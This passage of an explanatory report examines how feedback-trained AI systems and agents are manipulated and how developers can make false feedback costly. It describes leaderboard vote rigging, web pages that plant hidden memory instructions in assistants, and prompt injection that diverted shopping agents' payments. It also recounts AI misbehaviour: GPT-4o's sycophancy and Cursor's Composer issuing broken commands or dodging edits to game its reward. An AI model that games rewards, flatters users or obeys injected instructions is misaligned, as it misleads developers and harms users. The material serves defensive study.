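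These worst cases do not show how often real raters lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their votes. Most raters probably do not know this. Paid raters may have a simpler motive. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who misreport their preferences to gain influence or pay, and points out that they have more opportunity to do so when they rate the same system repeatedly.

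#### Votes that rank models

The incentive to cheat is clearest on public leaderboards, where a high rank can bring a company customers and investors. On LMArena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same formula that reward models use.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, added simulated votes to a public set of about 100,000 real ones covering 55 models. A manipulator could promote a model even with votes on pairs that did not include it, because those votes lower its competitors' scores. With at most 10,000 added votes, some models rose 15 to 20 places. A gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

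A manipulator can also promote a model without false votes, either by asking questions in a language the model handles unusually well or by entering copies of other models that it tends to beat. Combining all the methods raised one model by 45 places. The models' anonymity was a weak defence, since the researchers could identify models with published weights more than 80% of the time.

An earlier study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), used 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank. Both studies used copies of the data, so neither shows that anyone has done this on the live site. The votes directly change only the ranking, but a developer who uses it to decide which version of a model to release is learning from them. Fleisig and colleagues add that if researchers reuse the prompts to test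 new models, a manipulator's choice of questions will affect those tests too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can mislead even when every rater is honest, because a rating records which answer someone preferred but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that if a model's better answers also tend to favour a certain brand, people will choose them for their quality, and training on those ratings will strengthen the brand bias along with the quality.

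Something similar happened on a large scale when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update unintentionally made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It describes this as an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed.

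OpenAI's testing did not stop the release. The automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of vote that the training had rewarded. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

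By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It could act this quickly because the flattery appeared in many kinds of conversations. A bias towards one brand would appear only when someone asked about that kind of product, so it could last much longer.

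### Training on what users do

Votes are easy to give and to fake, so a developer may prefer to learn from how people use a model's output. Cursor Tab, for example, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Cursor, its maker, says the training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so the company has to release each new version to users to keep training the model.

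Cursor now does the same with Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a comparison with the earlier version, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

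The model also learned to get around the reward in two ways. Composer often issues commands to do things such as read files, and Cursor originally left sessions with invalid commands out of the training data. So Composer learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the bad reward. Later it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. The share of sessions with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Market makers trained with heavy penalties can fail in a similar way, by hardly trading at all.

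Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users who want to finish their work will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But in both of these cases it did not. Cursor discovered the drop in edits by monitoring the model, while the reward showed no sign of a problem.

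Jackson and colleagues do not mention any attempt by outsiders to steer Composer. A software company that wanted Composer to recommend its products could have people accept edits that used those products and reject edits that did not. This would take more work than clicking a thumbs-up button, and each update draws on so many sessions that a few false ones might have little effect. But Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Fewer people would train each version, so each person would have more influence.

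### Writing to an assistant's memory

Companies have already tried to influence AI assistants through their memory. Many assistants save facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found web pages with a button that offered to summarise the page with an AI assistant. Clicking the button also gave the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

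In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All were legitimate businesses. They could use ready-made tools marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers, so an attempt cost them almost nothing.

Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked. Their success varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. A planted note affects only the person who clicked, who can find and delete it in the assistant's settings. But that person has little reason to look, and may mistake a recommendation influenced by the note weeks later for the assistant's own judgement.

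### Agents that buy and sell

A counterparty can also exploit an AI agent without making any lasting change. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and other agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each shopping agent had to find the business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

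Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up reviews and warnings about rivals. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model. The results varied widely between models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger form of prompt injection.
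- GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection.

These models date from 2025, so the results say little about which current models are safe.

A business could also exploit any of the models without lying, by replying first. The models accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so it had more to gain from answering quickly than from improving its offer.

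The agents in this market did not learn from earlier purchases, so both the false claims and the quick replies exploited a fixed policy, as the two traders in Oslo did. Both would have worked just as well on the next customer.

#### A shop that forgot its lessons

An agent that runs for months can also carry changes from one customer to the next. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for its context window.

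Anthropic reports that in the first phase, employees persuaded the agent to give many discounts and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

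The customers won their discounts by persuasion, and there is little sign that they permanently changed the agent's policy. Nothing else changed it either, so the same requests kept working and the agent, like the program in Oslo, kept making the same loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better tools and records, and added a second agent as its manager. Losing weeks became rare, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the agent gave away half as many items. These figures overstate the improvement, because the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Employees were also getting tired of asking for deals.

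The employees then tried other tricks, some of which had wider effects. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the manager. The agent believed this, confused the name with the job, and announced that a member of staff was now its chief executive. The people running the experiment then stepped in. Other employees persuaded the agent to end all its messages with a particular emoji or phrase. The change was trivial, but it reached every customer, and a false note about a supplier or a price could spread the same way.

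Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the two kinds of exploitation are connected, because raters reward a model for being agreeable, as ChatGPT's users did, and customers later take advantage of that agreeableness.

### How far the comparison with trading holds

False trades risk money, and even the traders in Oslo lost some on failed attempts, but submitting false ratings usually takes only time. At one vote a minute, the 100 votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would take less than two hours.

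The manipulator also doesn't need to earn the money back from the model. A company that gets an assistant to recommend it profits from the people who follow the advice. Huberman and Stanzl's condition, under which no round trip makes a profit, doesn't protect against this because the manipulator makes no round trip. The closest case in finance is the trader who accepts a small loss on Bitcoin to win a larger bet on its price.

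The rewards are less certain, however. A trader in Oslo knew within minutes whether the method had worked, but someone who votes for a false answer doesn't know whether the developer will use the vote, when the next update will come, or whether the vote will have the intended effect. This uncertainty probably deters people who only want a quick profit, but not companies that can try at almost no cost.

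Informed traders can also profit by correcting a manipulated price, but nobody earns anything by correcting a false rating. If the subject is obscure, there may be no honest ratings to offset the false one.

The largest difference from markets is in how the damage shows. A market maker's losses appear in its account, often within minutes, with exceptions such as the bots that sold bets on XRP, whose mistake became clear only when the contract settled. But corrupted ratings can look like success, because the developer uses the ratings to measure success. The regret guarantees don't help either, because here the counterparty supplies the recorded payoffs.

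Honest users may not notice a loss either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings in an office market. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions that randomly assigned each person a strong or weak model as their agent. For the same item, the strong model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

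The people with weaker agents did not notice. The average fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, was 4.05 for the strong model's deals and 4.06 for the weak model's. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results from the weak one. Although nobody in this market was trying to cheat, an agent trained on these fairness ratings would have learned almost nothing about getting a good price. An agent trained on the prices would have learned how to get one.

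Unlike market makers, developers can wait. They can hold back suspicious ratings, test a new version before releasing it and restore the old one if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did within days. This advantage shrinks as updates come faster, and Cursor's cycle leaves only a few hours for all these steps. Waiting hardly helps with memory, because a planted note takes effect after the model's release and in one person's account, where the developer's tests of the model can't find it.

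## Making false feedback costly

Sending a false rating takes almost no money or effort. A developer who can't tell false ratings from honest ones can still try to make the false ones not worth sending, either by increasing the money or effort each one takes or by reducing its effect. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the choice between the two.

### When a false signal pays

Suppose an agent keeps an estimate of something, such as a product's quality, and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each signal it receives. A manipulator sends a signal that lies d above the current estimate, pays c to send it, and gains Q for each unit by which the estimate rises. The signal raises the estimate by ηd, so it pays only if

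ηQd > c

Suppose Q = 100, d = 10 and c = 150. With η = 0.2, the first false signal moves the estimate by 2 and earns 200. The remaining gap is then 8, so a second signal earns 160. A third would earn 128, which is less than it costs, so the manipulator stops after two with a profit of 60. With η = 0.1, the first signal would earn only 100, so the manipulator has no reason to send it.

This protection also makes the agent slower to learn from honest users. When the true value changes, the agent needs about 3 honest signals to adjust its estimate by half of the change with η = 0.2, and about 7 with η = 0.1.

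Slower learning also fails against a manipulator who profits for as long as the estimate stays wrong. With η = 0.2, one false signal creates an error of 2, and later honest signals shrink it to 1.6, 1.28 and so on. These errors add up to 10. With η = 0.1, the error starts at 1 but fades more slowly, and the total is again 10. A company that earns money from each day's recommendations would gain as much from the slow agent as from the fast one.

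The developer therefore needs other remedies as well.

| Remedy | Effect in the model | Cost to honest users | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for each signal | Raises c | Fewer people respond | Manipulators with enough to gain will pay |
| Weight signals by stake or track record | Lowers η for unproven senders | Newcomers and small customers count for less | Rich manipulators, and patient ones who start out honest |
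| Cap each party's influence | Limits the total shift | Large honest participants count for less | Many accounts run by one party |
| Delay updates or make them in batches | Lowers Q if the gain is short-lived | Corrections arrive late | Manipulators who can wait |
| Check signals against data no counterparty supplies | Cancels the shift and can cost the sender future influence | Small where such data exist | Matters of taste |
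| Decline to interact | Sets η to zero for that party | Honest strangers lose access | The same party can return under a new name |

Markets already use some of these methods. A market maker that moves its quotes in proportion to an order's size is weighting the order by stake, which Timber Hill's program failed to do. Polymarket's switch to a 60-second average price worked like batching.

### The price of a vote

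*LMArena*, the leaderboard that ranks language models by visitors' votes, shows what charging can achieve. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of an attack that needs N actions:

cost = (N / m) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of identifying the models

Here m is the number of actions the site allows per account. Without any defences, one account could perform every action, and the attacker would pay only about $440, for software that recognises the anonymous models. The site already had some defences, and its operators knew of no attack.

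Requiring a login raises the price of an account, and limiting how often each account can vote lowers m. Logging in is little trouble for honest visitors, since most already have an email address, but they may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. The site could also ignore votes on repeated prompts. The attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 per vote on a new prompt and new recognition software. In a simulation, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, so the prompts would cost nearly $7,000, which a company whose funding depends on its rank could easily afford.

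Software that looks for unusual voting catches attackers who vote at random on models they don't care about, but misses those who copy the public ranking. If the site published a slightly inaccurate ranking, copying it would expose an attacker. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the ranking less useful. Neither method stops someone who hires many real people to vote.

Making votes expensive does not prevent other ways of manipulating a ranking. In Fleisig and colleagues' experiments, adding ten copies of one well-chosen model moved a different model from 19th place to fourth without any false votes.

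### Weighting opinions by money spent

A manipulator can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for a rating system that makes extra accounts useless. They used records of 66.1 million payments by AI agents for online services, with a median payment of one cent.

A buyer's agent may choose a new service by looking at what similar buyers pay for. A manipulator can exploit this by creating fake buyers that pay the manipulator's own service, losing only the transaction fees. Anduin therefore counts a stranger's payments to a new service only up to the amount the stranger has spent at services the buyer already uses. A fake buyer that spends $1 at one of those services and $1,000 at the manipulator's service adds at most $1 to the rating. Splitting the $1 among ten fake buyers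 does not raise this limit.

Ramji and colleagues tested this on 813 buyers who later tried a new service. The table shows how often each rule's top recommendation was the service the buyer chose, and how much a manipulator would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Correct top recommendation | Cost of first place |
|---|---|---|
| Amount spent by similar buyers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
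| Number of similar buyers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin's most accurate version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The protection reduced accuracy very little, but whether an attack cost of $8,259 is enough to deter a manipulator depends on how much the manipulator would gain. These buyers spent $41,331 in 90 days, so the attack would be profitable if it diverted much more than a fifth of that. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

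The guarantee also assumes that the manipulator owns none of the services the buyer already uses, because a manipulator who owned one would get back the money it spent there too. Honest newcomers bear most of the burden, because a new service has no rating until a similar buyer tries it, and a new buyer sees no ratings at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list of approved services. Such a list excludes all other services, and its usefulness depends on how well and how quickly one authority can check applicants.

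### Track records and outside evidence

Where a developer can eventually learn the truth, a person's influence can depend on past accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* studies a navigation service that asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested. The service later checks their answers against delayed data from sensors in the road. After each round, it multiplies a driver's weight by

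1 − α × (reported probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if not, and α sets the size of the penalty. With several questions in a round, it uses the average squared error.

Under this formula, a driver who wants to keep a high weight does best by reporting honestly. A driver who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.28 if they report 0.8. Other reasonable-looking formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the service gave a weight of 1 for answers within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for answers within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The same driver would expect a weight of 0.3 if they reported 0.6 and twice that if they reported 0.8. Weighting drivers by how often they agree with the majority is no better, since they can gain by guessing what others will say.

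The paper describes its method as responsive to accurate newcomers, but under its bound they can take a long time to overtake established drivers. With ten drivers and 1,000 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.045. A newcomer who starts with a tenth of an established driver's weight and has an expected squared error 0.1 lower could then need up to 509 rounds to overtake that driver.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes drivers want weight for its own sake. A company could report honestly until it had a high weight, then use that weight to get one false answer accepted. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that raters care about how the final model behaves, which seems closer to the motives of a company promoting its products.

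Payments could replace weights. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a classic scheme in which each participant pays for the loss their preferences impose on others. The system learns those preferences in test rounds, where neither the outcome nor the payments depend on anyone's answers. For opinions that no sensor can check, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, some of which pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. But an outsider who can earn more from a false answer than the scheme pays for a true one will still lie.

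### Using the median

Nobody can check how formal an assistant should be. In the earlier example, one rater out of five could pull the average up to 5 by exaggerating. If the developer used the median instead, the result would be the 4 that the other four raters wanted, whatever the fifth said.

Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values each feature of an answer, and how uncertain the estimate is.
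2. Take the median across raters, one feature at a time.
3. Work out how well each possible policy would do under the least favourable medians that fit the data.
4. Choose the policy that does best by this cautious measure.

Raters can still gain something by lying because of estimation errors. The limit on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves it.

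By accepting this small incentive and making further assumptions, the median method avoids the heavy loss of satisfaction that complete protection from lying can cause. Apart from constants and slowly growing terms, the limit on its shortfall from the best policy is

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where k is the number of raters, d is now the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The first part arises because the median differs from the average. More raters reduce it, but they increase the second part, which comes from estimation errors. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. So honest raters pay for the protection with more work, even when they all agree.

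The method also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently, but features often conflict. For example, a shorter answer may have to leave something out. The median protects against a liar with one account, but a liar with six accounts would outvote five honest raters on every feature.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that makes lying pointless. The developer draws one rater at random and follows that person's wishes. The rule is hard to recommend when raters disagree strongly, and extra accounts would again improve a manipulator's odds of being drawn.

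#### Who rates what

Equal participation does not guarantee equal influence either, even if everyone is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) considers an organiser who decides which person rates which item. Suppose Alice is stricter than Bob about health advice, while Bob is stricter about politics. If each gives one honest rating, the organiser will collect more "unsafe" ratings by giving Alice the health question and Bob the political one than by doing the opposite.

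The researchers tested this with 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos. The organiser used past ratings to predict who would give high or low scores and assigned raters to videos accordingly, without changing anyone's workload or the number of ratings per video. This could raise a trained model's scores by 3.6 points out of 100, or lower them by 3.5, compared with assignments that ignored past ratings. On chatbot safety, the share of answers that the model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points in one split of the data and by 5 in another.

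Setting some of the assignments by a rule that ignores people's judgements narrowed the gap in the video test, but it leaves the organiser less freedom to match people with subjects they know well.

### Limits on trading agents

An exchange can cap a trader's influence by limiting their orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits in a simulated market whose quotes shifted towards the side with more waiting orders. The quotes followed a fixed rule, so the study concerns a spoofer's immediate influence, not its effect on learning.

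A limit on the size of each order would reject one order for 60 units but accept six orders for 10 units each. The researchers therefore added a cap on the total quantity an account had waiting on one side of the market, measured against the usual quantity at the best price. A search program then looked for sequences of false orders that would move the quotes without triggering an alert.

It found such sequences for most of the price responses tested, and none of them triggered an alert on new simulated price paths. Real share prices move more sharply than simulated ones. The sequences found without any limits triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 twelve-minute periods when the researchers replayed them on real prices. Repeating the search on real prices reduced the number of periods with alerts to 3 or 4, but in two of three cases most of the gain disappeared or was no longer detectable.

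Comparing the best sequences found on simulated prices with and without the cap gives a rough idea of the cap's effect:

- A cap of twice the usual quantity cut the gain from moving the quotes by 37% to 44%. Most honest traders were unaffected, but a market maker that left large orders waiting traded 31% less, with no clear change in profit.
- A cap equal to the usual quantity cut the gain by 59% to 67% and almost entirely shut out both of the large honest market makers.

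These figures depend on how prices respond to orders. When only orders near the best price could move the quotes, the looser cap removed at most about a quarter of the gain, and sometimes none of it.

The sequences also lost money overall, because the trader paid the spread on its real trades and recovered only part of it from the shifted quotes. In the model's terms, c was already greater than ηQd. The gain from shifting the quotes would interest someone with another stake in the price, such as a bet on where it will settle.

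A second control blocked accounts that cancelled more than 90% of their orders. Honest market makers also cancel often, to update their quotes. In a one-hour session with this control and the looser cap, a large honest market maker traded 75% less than it did without them.

Detection had a similar drawback. A detector trained on order patterns caught all 2,400 test sessions that used the sequences found by the search, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker. It had been trained on the same family of sequences, all of which ended in a market order, so it might miss a manipulator who traded differently.

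Counting alerts can make a control look better than it is. If a cap stops an account at twice the usual quantity and an alert requires three times the usual quantity, the alert can never occur. Something similar happened when Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as an honest market maker. Without controls, it accidentally traded with its own orders in 12 of 60 sessions. With controls, it never did, because the system rejected the orders, and its completed trading fell by about 15%. Most of the 89 rejections came from a limit on how many prices it could quote, and only 9 came from the cap on total orders.

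### Continuous learning or reviewed updates

Some developers would rather freeze an agent and update it only after a review. The best argument for this is that benchmark results, searches for dangerous behaviour and outside approval all apply to exact weights, and may not hold once the model changes. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this loss of certification as the main drawback of updating a released model. A review also gives the developer time to remove suspicious feedback, and leaves a manipulator unsure whether a false signal will ever affect the agent.

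The argument for continuous learning is that a frozen agent repeats its mistakes. Tablan (2026) points out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent that solves a difficult request today has to start from zero if it gets the same request tomorrow. Freezing also leaves existing weaknesses in place, as the traders in Oslo found. A market maker that waited for a review before changing its prices would lose money to every informed trader in the meantime.

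Neither side has a complete defence. Adversarial training prepares a policy for attacks but does not verify later feedback, and a no-swap-regret rule protects a learner only if its records of past payoffs are accurate. A review can also miss a narrow change. In the experiment with false votes about an invented animal, the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

One compromise is to freeze the agent's weights and let it learn through written notes. Tablan's system turns each task's outcome, or a user's correction, into rules that the agent can look up later. Success rates rose for both models Tablan tested, but did not improve without this memory.

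*Membrane* (2026) compares using notes with updating weights in a filter that blocks harmful requests. The table shows results on types of attack the filter had not seen. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| Filter | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Memory fixed before the test | 84.8 |
| Memory updated during the test | 90.9 |
| Weights updated during the test | 92.0 |

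The filter with updated weights scored slightly higher but wrongly refused 14.4% of harmless requests, three times as many as the one with an updated memory. A person can also read a bad note in memory and delete it, while the effect of a false signal on the weights is hard to find. This only helps if someone checks the memory, and the companies that planted recommendations in assistants' memories relied on users not checking.

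A developer can also act on some kinds of feedback faster than others. A market maker can update its quotes immediately after each trade, because trades cost money and later trades correct errors, while its owner reviews any change to the rule that sets the quotes. A chatbot's developer has less reason to hurry, because a thumbs-up costs nothing to fake and the judgment it records will usually still hold next week.
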